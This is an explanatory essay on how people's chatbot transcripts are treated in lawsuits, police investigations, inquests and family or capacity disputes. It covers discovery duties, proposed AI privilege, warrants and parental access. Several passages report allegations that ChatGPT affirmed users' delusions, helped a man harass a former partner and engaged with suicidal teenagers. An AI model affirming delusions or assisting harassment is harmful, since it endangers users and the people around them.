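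A man who deletes one conversation out of shame can reasonably argue that he wasn't trying to hide evidence. That would be harder to argue if he deleted every message about his sleep the day after the company asked for them. State courts use different tests, and some punish careless losses more harshly.

To comply, he should stop deleting relevant chats, turn off any automatic deletion and save an export. If he has just deleted something, his lawyer should immediately ask OpenAI to keep its copy before the company erases it. He should avoid discussing the crash in temporary chats. The duty covers only relevant evidence, so he can still delete unrelated chats, such as recipes, but a judge may be suspicious of any large deletion at that point.

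### What sharing adds to the risk

The dangers people associate with giving transcripts to therapists often exist as soon as the AI company stores the text. Even if the man had never shown his psychiatrist anything, the delivery company could still have demanded his messages.

| Possible event | If he has shared nothing | If the psychiatrist has filed ten pages |
|---|---|---|
| The company demands the messages from him | Yes | Yes |
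| The company subpoenas OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| His medical records include the messages | No | Yes |
| A copy survives after he and OpenAI delete theirs | Only if someone else saved one | Yes |
| The company learns which pages he thought mattered | Only if he reveals it | Probably, if it gets the file |

The main added risk of sharing a transcript comes from the medical record. The order that protected Warner's ChatGPT material also required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. She had said that her previous lawyer already held signed releases, and the order does not discuss therapist privilege. If one of those therapists had kept an AI transcript in Warner's ordinary file, a broad release could have given it to the company without any separate argument about AI.

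This creates a risk for patients who use chatbots to prepare their cases. *Morgan* and *Warner* protect such chats unless the patient discloses them to an adversary or makes it much more likely that an adversary will get them. Showing them to a therapist would not ordinarily count as disclosure to an adversary. But if the patient is suing over his mental health, he has reason to expect that the company he is suing will obtain his therapist's records. The company could then argue that he gave up the protection by putting his legal strategy in that file. He would be safer giving those conversations only to his lawyer.

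Sharing can also help him. If he deleted a conversation by mistake, the psychiatrist's copy could replace it and spare him a penalty. If the insomnia did get much worse after the crash, messages he gave her before the crash would show how he was sleeping then, and the company could hardly say he had invented them for the lawsuit.

Even if the psychiatrist keeps no copy of the transcript and writes only a short note, that note may become evidence, and it will probably record that the man's low mood began before August. He cannot make that fact privileged by telling his psychiatrist. If the company's lawyer asks him under oath when his insomnia began, he has to answer truthfully, even if nobody obtains the transcript.

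### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting a court order to preserve deleted chats in the New York Times case. He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that young people were using ChatGPT as a therapist, and objected that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over what they had said. In November 2025 the historian Nils Gilman proposed an "AI interaction privilege" in The New York Times. The privilege would protect people who turn to AI for advice or emotional support, with exceptions similar to a therapist's duty to warn.

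Legislatures could create a privilege for chatbot conversations, and federal judges can recognise new privileges "in the light of reason and experience". The Supreme Court used that power in *Jaffee*, partly because all 50 states already had some form of therapist privilege. Federal judges would probably want similar agreement among the states before recognising a chatbot privilege.

The best case for a privilege concerns people who have nobody else to ask. A patient who can afford weekly therapy can speak under the protection of *Jaffee*, while a patient on a waiting list who tells a chatbot the same things may have no privilege. Dominguez Braswell made a related argument that litigants without lawyers would be at a further disadvantage if only people with lawyers could protect their preparation.

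Ira Robbins, a law professor, opposes a privilege for AI conversations in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). In a passage that Rakoff quotes, he argues that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline. A supporter could reply that *Jaffee* rested mainly on the need for patients to speak freely, and many people speak more freely to a chatbot. But a therapist's duties also protect the patient and, sometimes, people the patient threatens. Extending the privilege to chatbots would give companies the legal status of a profession without those duties, unless lawmakers imposed them too.

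Another objection follows from the reasoning in *Jaffee*. The Supreme Court thought the privilege would deprive courts of little evidence because, without it, much of that evidence would never exist. But people already tell chatbots a great deal about their health without any privilege, so extending it to chats would deprive courts of evidence that does exist. This could change if people became more cautious after seeing chats used in court. No one appears to know how many users understand the present rules, and those who believe their chats are already protected would not write differently if lawmakers protected them.

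A privilege for all AI conversations would be very broad, because people use the same chatbot to discuss grief, write a spreadsheet and plan a fraud, sometimes in one conversation. A narrower law could cover only conversations in which someone seeks help with their health, but judges would have to read disputed chats to decide which qualified.

### Whose evidence a privilege would hide

OpenAI has a financial interest in this debate because conversations with its chatbot are evidence in lawsuits against it. In a letter to the court in the New York Times case, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company objected to handing over 20 million conversations and compared the demand to allowing people who sue Google to look through the emails of millions of users. Many of the chatbot's users would have agreed, but when a company is the defendant, protecting users' privacy can also keep evidence of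 its conduct out of court.

A patient who sues over what a chatbot told him has less to fear as long as the privilege belongs to him, because he can waive it, as a patient can waive the privilege for therapy. If the statute also gave the company the privilege, OpenAI could try to block him from using the chatbot's side of the conversation. Even if only users held the privilege, he might be unable to get other people's conversations to show that the chatbot had given the same dangerous advice before and that the company knew.

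A privilege over chatbot conversations would leave people who never used the chatbot in the worst position. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend stalked her and that ChatGPT affirmed his delusions and helped him harass and threaten her. She also alleges that his account contains a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". If he held a privilege over those chats, he could refuse to release the evidence she needs against the company. In December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. A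 privilege without an exception for such lawsuits could have kept those conversations from the plaintiffs as well as the public.

Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by giving the privilege only to the user, barring the company from invoking it in its own defence, and making an exception for claims that the chatbot caused harm. Judges could still remove names and restrict who reads other users' conversations.

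Even a well-drafted privilege would probably not have helped the man after his crash. If it copied the rules for therapy, it would include the exception for patients who sue over their mental state, and he would still have to produce his messages about insomnia. A limit on discovery that required opponents to identify the subject and dates they need before demanding any AI conversations would help him more. This limit would apply whether or not the chatbot resembled a therapist, and people harmed by a chatbot could still obtain the evidence.

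A privilege could also make sharing riskier, because people usually waive a privilege when they disclose the protected words to an outsider. If a man gave his psychiatrist ten pages of the 1,700-page file, an opposing lawyer could argue that he had waived the privilege in those pages, or even in the rest of the file. To prevent this, the statute would need to provide that giving a transcript to a clinician or lawyer in confidence does not waive the privilege, and that releasing some pages to anyone else does not waive it for the others.

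## Giving transcripts to police, regulators and coroners

The delivery company can demand the sleepless man's messages only through a lawsuit, but a detective can ask him for them. Handing them over is a voluntary disclosure if he is free to refuse, and a compelled disclosure if a warrant, subpoena or court order requires him or the AI company to do so.

To get a warrant, US police have to persuade a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and describe what they want. A patient who volunteers his transcript gets neither safeguard. He can set his own limits, but he has to do so before the police have the file.

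### How US police get chats

Police often get chats from the person who typed them. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), an August Washington Post investigation, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Some were civil suits, and the true number is probably higher because police do not have to present everything they obtain. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the reporters that chats often reach criminal cases because users let officers look through their phones, which he said they shouldn't do.

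Ryan Schaefer, a student at Missouri State University, was one of these users. In September 2025 police woke him to ask about 17 damaged cars in a campus parking lot, and he let them search his phone. At 3:47 on the morning of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he would be in if he had smashed several cars. Later he asked whether anyone could know it was him. Police arrested him on the basis of those messages. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. If he had refused the search, police would generally have needed a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that an arrest alone does not entitle them to search a phone.

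Police can also request records from the company. The Stored Communications Act sets out the legal process they need for each kind of data. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy for government agencies, US police need at least a subpoena for a user's name or payment details and a warrant for prompts, replies and files. They must identify the account and the period. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, except where the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. It will also preserve data for 90 days at an agency's request, and for another 90 if asked. That could save a victim's recently deleted chats while police apply for a warrant.

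Anthropic encourages agencies to ask the customer first where possible. This gives the user a say, but he may also face a detective's request with no judge involved.

Sometimes the company contacts the authorities itself. OpenAI uses software to scan for dangerous behaviour, and human reviewers decide whether a chat shows an imminent and credible risk to others. In May 2026 the company alerted the FBI to Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, as Waldvogel and De Vynck report.

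The companies publish counts of government requests, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has the most recent figures.

| Company and period | Requests for chat content | Content requests that led to disclosure | Requests for account details | Account-detail requests that led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 57 | 43 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 224 | 146 |
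| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | Not stated | 620 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 7 |

Requests to OpenAI for chat content almost doubled between the last two reporting periods. The Post's figure of more than 80 accounts for late 2025 covers only the 84 whose content OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI disclosed other details, such as names and email addresses, for 307 accounts. These numbers are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but they exclude cases where a user unlocked a phone for an officer, as well as national security demands, which US companies may report only in broad ranges.

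### Whether police need a warrant

OpenAI's policy requires a warrant for chat content, but a company can change its policy. Whether the law also requires one is not settled.

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, with email and remote data storage in mind. It protects the contents of "electronic communications" held by certain providers. It is debatable whether a question to a chatbot counts as one when no other person receives it. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a company's website as electronic communications, and search queries as contents. She thinks the chatbot's replies qualify too. She also notes that a federal agent relied on the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but concedes that the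 agent may have copied the wording from a template.

Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy lawyers largely agreed with her but acknowledged that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the attacker's chats sealed, but the judge found on December 3, 2026, that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reports. The judge was deciding what the public could see in a civil case, so the ruling does not mean that police can obtain chats without a warrant. Even so, a defendant would be unwise to rely on the Act, which does not itself provide for excluding evidence that police obtain in breach of it.

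The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, gives him a better chance of having the evidence excluded. The main obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976, but declined to extend it to 127 days of phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided how the doctrine applies to chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

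In June the Supreme Court strengthened the case for protecting transcripts. In *Chatrie v. United States*, it held six to three that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's location history from Google. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The majority likened the location history to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

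The holding covers only location data. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) therefore advises lawyers to rely also on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails. That decision binds federal courts in only four states, but most courts will probably require a warrant for ChatGPT conversations, because they are much more like emails than bank statements.

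A warrant requirement would not keep chats out of a criminal case. In *United States v. Kim*, a defendant charged with securities fraud asked a Manhattan judge to quash a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that they would reveal his defence strategy. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that the judge refused in June 2026, but left him free to claim privilege over particular items later.

### A victim, a witness and a possible suspect

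Suppose a woman's partner has been hitting her for five months. After each assault she tells ChatGPT what he did, because she is afraid to tell anyone she knows. By the time she goes to the police, she can no longer say which weekend he broke her wrist. Her messages give the dates, and a detective can match them to a hospital visit, a neighbour's call and the partner's own texts. If his lawyer says she invented the abuse to win custody of their children, prosecutors can generally use messages she wrote before the custody dispute to rebut him.

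If a man hears shouting next door one night and asks a chatbot at 11:40 whether he should call the police, the transcript records the time more reliably than his memory would. The detective needs only that exchange, not the man's questions about his undeclared cash income.

The sleepless man has more to lose. Suppose money disappears from his employer's safe in June and a detective says he just wants some help. The man offers his whole export to show that he was typing at home when the thief opened the safe, but it is a weak alibi because it shows only that someone was using his account. It also gives the detective a motive, since it contains his missed payments and his anger at his employer, along with a question about what happens to people who steal from work, which he asked after reading a news story.

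The woman's transcript is useful mainly as a record of what someone else did, which other evidence can confirm. His is a record of his own thoughts, and it may be impossible to confirm what he meant. In the prosecution over the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the government cited a question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire, though an anxious person might ask that as well as a guilty one.

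The man also gives up a possible defence by volunteering the file. The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, does not cover what he freely typed, but it may let him refuse an order to produce the file himself, because producing it would confirm that the account is his. He should talk to a lawyer before he gives the detective anything, even if the detective has described him as a witness.

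A woman who gives police her AI conversations about her partner's abuse may also give them evidence against herself. If she injured him while defending herself, a message saying that she wanted to kill him could make her a suspect. Even if she is never a suspect, US prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence they hold that helps the defendant. Her partner's lawyer could therefore read some of what she gave the police, perhaps including messages about her drinking or her plan to move away. She can limit this by handing over only the conversations about the abuse and keeping the complete export safe in case anyone accuses her of hiding the rest.

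### What consent covers

Under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a US case about a paper bag in a car, consent to a search covers what a reasonable person would have understood it to cover from the conversation with the officer. If a patient agrees to show a detective a neighbour's texts from one night, the detective probably can't open ChatGPT as well, but almost certainly can if the patient signs a form permitting a complete search of his phone. Police do not have to tell him that he may refuse.

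A user can withdraw consent while an officer is still looking through his phone, and the officer then has to stop unless she has a warrant or another legal basis. Withdrawing consent protects him much less once the police have a copy. In *United States v. Megahed* (2009), a federal judge in Florida refused to exclude evidence that the FBI found on a copy of a home computer's drive, although the family had withdrawn consent after agents made the copy. An exported transcript is also a copy, so the user should assume that he cannot get it back.

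What police may do with unrelated material depends on how they got it. A warrant for the man's messages about the safe should limit the search to relevant subjects and dates, and OpenAI's policy is to provide only the data that the warrant specifies. Under California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015, a warrant for digital information must also require police to seal anything unrelated to its purpose, and they need a court order to use the sealed material.

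No such limits apply when a user volunteers a full export without conditions. Police can generally read all of it, use any evidence of other crimes and pass the export to other agencies. A cooperative witness may therefore expose more of his life than a suspect whose chats the police obtained with a warrant.

The safest approach is to send only the relevant conversations, with a note stating the dates they cover and the investigation they are for. The note may not bind the police, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that the patient agreed to more. If the police need to check that the extract is genuine, the patient or his lawyer can show them the originals on the patient's screen.

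British law has a better procedure for phones. Under the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, officers who ask a victim or witness to agree to the extraction of information from a device must explain in writing what they are looking for and why. They may not apply undue pressure and must say that refusing will not by itself end the investigation. Campaigners had complained for years that police made rape victims choose between handing over their entire phones and seeing their cases dropped. The Act covers information on a device, so a victim who emails her ChatGPT export to a detective may not get the same written explanation, although data protection law still applies.

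### Regulators and coroners

A regulator or coroner may want a transcript because of what the chatbot did. If ChatGPT told the sleepless man to stop taking his medicine, his chats could be evidence of a dangerous product. He has less reason to fear handing them over because the company is being investigated, but a regulator's file can still reach other agencies or a court.

US consumer regulators take evidence from the public mainly through general complaint forms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has one, and so do state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. The forms work well enough for reporting a fraudulent shop but poorly for reporting a seven-week conversation in which the harm built up gradually. Regulators also use most complaints to look for patterns, not to resolve individual cases. A user should describe the problem briefly, say that the full record exists,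 and keep it in case an investigator asks for it.

These agencies have considerable power to demand the company's own documents. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its consumer protection law, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state can now seek internal safety reports and records of complaints through discovery.

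If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, a consumer regulator probably cannot force OpenAI to hand over a user's chats with a subpoena alone, and it cannot get a warrant because warrants are for criminal investigations. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act likely blocks subpoenas from private litigants too. The Act lets a provider release messages with the user's consent but does not require it to. The company could therefore use a law meant to protect users to keep evidence from its regulator. Users can avoid this problem by exporting their chats and sending them to the regulator themselves.

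In England and Wales, anyone with relevant evidence can send it to the coroner's office, so a friend with a shared link could forward the conversation. The coroner can order people and companies to produce documents, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most £1,000. OpenAI serves British users through its American company. Under its policy, it may respond to some foreign legal orders but expects others to come through a treaty or another arrangement between governments. Britain's data-sharing agreement with the United States covers serious crime, which most inquests do not involve.

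Coroners have a stronger way to obtain records when a child has died. The inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell relied heavily on her Instagram and Pinterest records and ended in 2022, almost five years after she died. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to provide information about a dead child's use of its service when a coroner needs it, and can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, and as passed it does not clearly cover a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content with each other.

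A transcript can also help people outside the family. If a coroner's investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to whoever could reduce that risk, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. A company would find it much harder to dismiss a report that quoted the chatbot's exact words than one that relied on a relative's memory of them.

### The argument over warrants

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs. It compares them to a handwritten diary and notes that people may ask a chatbot, for example, how to escape an abusive relationship. If police could read such questions without a warrant, people who need help might stop asking. EFF wants companies to warn users before complying with a demand, publish the number of demands they receive and fight bulk orders in court.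 The Electronic Privacy Information Center similarly urged the Supreme Court to protect phone location records in *Carpenter*.

Bulk orders such as reverse warrants are a particular danger to patients. Investigators use a reverse warrant to find out who typed a particular chat, rather than to get the chats of a suspect they have already named. In 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case knew their suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service, the investigators obtained a warrant for the account behind that prompt and another distinctive one.

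That request was narrow, since few people can have typed both prompts. But a similar warrant could cover everyone who had asked about abortion pills or a lethal dose of a sleeping tablet, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do with the crime. Pfefferkorn warns that such demands can become routine. After Google began complying with warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene, those warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants it received.

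Supporters of easier police access can point to cases where a chat might have revealed a killer's intentions. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* describes a Florida man charged with murdering two graduate students. Prosecutors allege that days before the students disappeared, he asked ChatGPT what would happen if a person was put in a garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. Police may lack probable cause until they see such a message, and getting a warrant takes time.

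The shooting in Tumbler Ridge seems to be the strongest example. OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. The attacker then opened another account and killed eight people the following February. A warrant requirement would not have prevented OpenAI from calling the police, because the company's policy and the Stored Communications Act both allow disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life. OpenAI did report Zhou. The Tumbler Ridge case therefore supports clearer rules on when companies must report a threat more than it supports letting police read chats without a judge's approval.

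Clearer reporting rules also have a drawback. If a company reported every frightening message, police would visit many people who were writing fiction or describing unwanted thoughts, and patients would learn not to tell the chatbot about such thoughts. If companies had to report only credible threats of serious violence against others, crisis services and clinicians would handle the sleepless man's question about not waking up.

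Legislators could settle the main uncertainty by adding a warrant clause to a chatbot bill. The clause would need to cover prompts, replies, uploaded files and saved memories, whether or not the Stored Communications Act covers them, and make an exception for emergencies. It should leave users free to give police the conversations they choose. It could also extend California's sealing rule to files that people volunteer, so that a victim who sent police her whole chatbot export would have at least as much protection as a suspect.

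## Who decides when the patient cannot

The sleepless man has so far been a competent adult who can decide for himself what to hand over. Some patients are too ill to decide, some are children, and some have died. Someone else may then have to decide whether to release the record, and the obvious person to ask is sometimes someone the patient wrote about in it.

### A patient too ill to decide

Suppose that the following spring the man stops sleeping and becomes manic. On Monday he wants to send his whole ChatGPT export to his psychiatrist, his employer and a newspaper, because he thinks it contains a cure for debt. By Wednesday he believes the psychiatrist works for the bank, and he refuses to let her see any of the export.

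Before she acts on either answer, she has to assess his capacity, which is a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an adult lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. US clinicians use a similar test and also ask whether the patient appreciates that the information applies to him. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and neither a diagnosis nor a foolish choice proves that they lack it.

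Because the test applies to one decision at a time, the man might be able to agree to show his psychiatrist last night's messages but not to send the export to a newspaper. To show her the messages, he only needs to understand that she will read them and may change his treatment. Sending the export would require him to understand that strangers will read about his brother's death and that he can never get the file back. Capacity can also return, as it did for Shah and Morrin's patient, whose doctors eventually let him refuse the drug.

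A mistaken refusal usually does less damage than a mistaken release. If the man refuses on Wednesday, the psychiatrist can examine him, talk to his family, and ask again on Friday. When a patient who seems to lack capacity offers everything, the psychiatrist should take only the pages she needs to treat him now. The case for overriding a refusal is strongest in an emergency where the record may contain information unavailable elsewhere, such as the name of a substance the patient has swallowed.

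If the patient lacks capacity and the decision cannot wait, a substitute makes it. In the United States this is usually a health care agent he appointed earlier, or a close relative if he appointed nobody. The substitute should choose what he would have chosen, or what is in his best interests if nobody knows what he would have chosen. In England and Wales the decision must always be in his best interests, but the decision-maker has to consider his past and present wishes. Detaining him in hospital does not by itself entitle the staff to read his phone.

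The patient's wishes are hard to infer. He told the chatbot things he had told nobody else, so he would probably object to his family reading them. But when he was well, he showed his psychiatrist some messages about his sleep and mood, which is fair evidence that he would let her see similar ones now. His sister is the person most likely to decide for him, and he told the chatbot a good deal about her divorce. She can authorise the psychiatrist to read certain pages without reading them herself.

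If nobody can unlock the man's phone, someone acting for him may have to request those pages from the company that holds them. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (RUFADAA, 2015) is a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It covers fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else, including agents under a power of attorney and court-appointed conservators, who manage a person's property. An agent can obtain the contents of the man's communications only if his power of attorney expressly says so, and a conservator generally needs his consent or a court order. The company then has up to 60 days to comply, and the episode will probably be over by then.

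An advance instruction would help more. Many US states recognise psychiatric advance directives, in which patients write down, while they are well, how they want clinicians to treat them when they are ill. The man could write that if he is admitted again, his psychiatrist may read his conversations from the previous four weeks, his sister may obtain them for the psychiatrist, and nobody may send them to his employer. Under RUFADAA, users can give consent in a power of attorney "or other record", so a carefully worded directive could also authorise his sister to request the conversations from OpenAI.

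He should also say whether the instruction still applies if he objects when ill. Otherwise, if he does object, his psychiatrist will face a frightened patient refusing what he agreed to in writing when he was well. States differ on whether a patient without capacity can revoke a directive. Even where he can't, a clinician should hesitate to read his chats over his protests unless she expects to learn something important, because he may remember it long after he recovers and trust her less.

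A patient who hands over a transcript while seriously ill should get the chance to reconsider once well. If he lacked capacity at the time, his agreement was never valid consent, although reading the transcript may still have been lawful as emergency care. He can ask the clinic to return what it did not use. He can also decide whether the transcript may be used for new purposes, such as a published case report, research or a lawsuit, and the clinic should treat silence as a refusal.

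### A parent and a teenager's account

The parents of Aquilina's 13-year-old patient found her chats by confiscating her phone, which required no legal right to her account. A parent who takes a child's phone sees what is on it at the time, and the child usually notices that it is gone. A legal right to the account would let a parent read everything from another device, every day, and search it with software. Such a right could also benefit a parent who no longer lives with the child.

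In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents of children under 13 a right to review the personal information that an online service has collected from their child. In the EU and the UK, the right of access belongs to the child, though a parent can use it on behalf of one who is too young to understand it.

Under OpenAI's parental controls, launched in September 2025, a parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours or turn off ChatGPT's memory but cannot read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI may alert the parent if its reviewers think the teenager is in serious danger of self-harm.

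The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in the Senate with two other senators in April 2026, would go much further. It would put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. For teenagers, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before creating an account, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. Family accounts would have limits on time and memory, as well as tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand a child's or teen's chatbot use at scale", in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026).

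EFF objected to the bill in July. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) points out that the company would have to offer parents a "full record" of a teenager's conversations and alert them if the teenager tried to get around the controls. Parents of teenagers could decline the family account, but every provider would still have to build the system. EFF argues that the resulting archive would attract hackers and civil litigants, and could reach the wrong person in a family dispute. It also objects to treating a 17-year-old like an eight-year-old, since a 17-year-old can borrow a library book without a parent's permission.

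The bill's supporters reasonably reply that parents cannot respond to a danger they don't know about. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide, and his parents found his conversations with ChatGPT only afterwards. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the bill flawed but right to emphasise parents, since parental controls, unlike bans, can suit different families. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would leave parents even less choice, because EFF says it "simply blocks minors from AI companions altogether".

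Suppose a 15-year-old girl whose stepfather hits her asks a chatbot whether this counts as abuse and what would happen if she told a teacher. Under the CHATBOT Act, whoever manages the family account could read both questions. If her stepfather manages it, he could learn that she is thinking of reporting him before she has told anyone who could protect her. If her mother manages it, the mother may take his side or leave the page open on a shared computer. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* notes that the bill is also vague about how companies should verify who a child's parent is.

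Medical privacy law has dealt with this problem for decades. HIPAA usually lets parents see a child's records, but a provider can refuse if it reasonably believes that the parent has abused or may endanger the child and that access would not be in the child's interests. That exception would be hard to copy into a chatbot law. A doctor knows the patient and can make the judgement, but a chatbot company would have to search every teenager's conversations for signs of abuse, and would miss some. A notice that it had withheld part of the record might be enough to warn the stepfather.

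It would be safer for the law to give parents of teenagers control over settings and crisis alerts, but no standing access to the conversations. Alerts about abuse should go to someone outside the home instead. A teenager could release the records herself to a school counsellor, a doctor or a lawyer. Many states let teenagers consent to some counselling without a parent, and a teenager who can see a counsellor in confidence should be able to show that counsellor her chats. If she is too frightened or too young to decide, a court can appoint someone independent to decide for her. A real drawback of this rule is that some parents would miss warning signs they would have caught by reading everything, though they could still ask to see the phone.

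The girl's chats could also matter if she later sued a chatbot company over her mental health, because the company could blame her home life instead. In September 2026, social media companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. A parent who sues on a child's behalf may have their own reasons to leave out the pages about home.

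### The Soelberg and Adams lawsuits

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot confirmed his delusion that his mother and others were plotting against him.

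First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court on December 11, 2025. Its complaint draws on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media, in which the bank says ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking. OpenAI had declined to give Adams's estate the full chat history, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The bank also alleges that the chats belonged to Soelberg's estate under OpenAI's own terms, and that OpenAI refused that estate's request for them. In its first statement, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits.

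The missing logs could decide the case. The posted conversations show what ChatGPT said about surveillance and poisoning plots, but the most important evidence would be what it said about his mother in the last days of her life. ChatGPT may have encouraged him, tried to calm him or never learned what he was planning. Unlike the bank, OpenAI can find out which of these happened.

Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed a separate suit in federal court on December 29. The state case concerns the killing and the federal case the suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because it overlapped with the state case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg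 refused in April 2026 because ChatGPT might have contributed to the two deaths in different ways. A single transcript could therefore help one estate and hurt the other, for example if ChatGPT had talked Soelberg out of harming himself while agreeing that his mother was dangerous.

The bank's case has moved more slowly. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with *Raine* and ten other lawsuits, over the objections of the bank and Adam Raine's father. The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also barred discovery motions until a new judge took over. Until then, the bank could negotiate for the logs but could not ask a court to make OpenAI produce them. Families were still fighting their cases in San Francisco in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The website of Lyons's law firm, Hagens Berman,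 also listed her case as active, now before Judge William Orrick. The February and April rulings dealt with how and where the cases should proceed, and neither decided who is entitled to Soelberg's chats.

### What the Raines had

Adam Raine's parents started in a much stronger position because they had his phone. They could quote his conversations in their first complaint in August 2025, and they are suing "individually and as successors-in-interest" to their son, so they also bring the claims he could have brought himself. In KQED's report, another father, Charbel Habib, could say that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT.

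OpenAI used the same record to defend itself against the Raines' lawsuit. In November 2025 it told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also cited Adam's statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. According to the parents' complaint, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Both numbers can be right, and a jury would need to see the surrounding messages to weigh them. Because both sides have the chats, each can check how the other uses them.

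### What an executor can obtain

RUFADAA has a separate rule for the content of a dead person's electronic communications. An executor can get it only if the user consented or a court orders it. Otherwise, the executor gets a catalogue of the people the user communicated with, their electronic addresses, and the dates and times. This is useful for email, since a message from a bank reveals that an account exists, but a catalogue of ChatGPT messages might show little more than when Soelberg exchanged messages with OpenAI.

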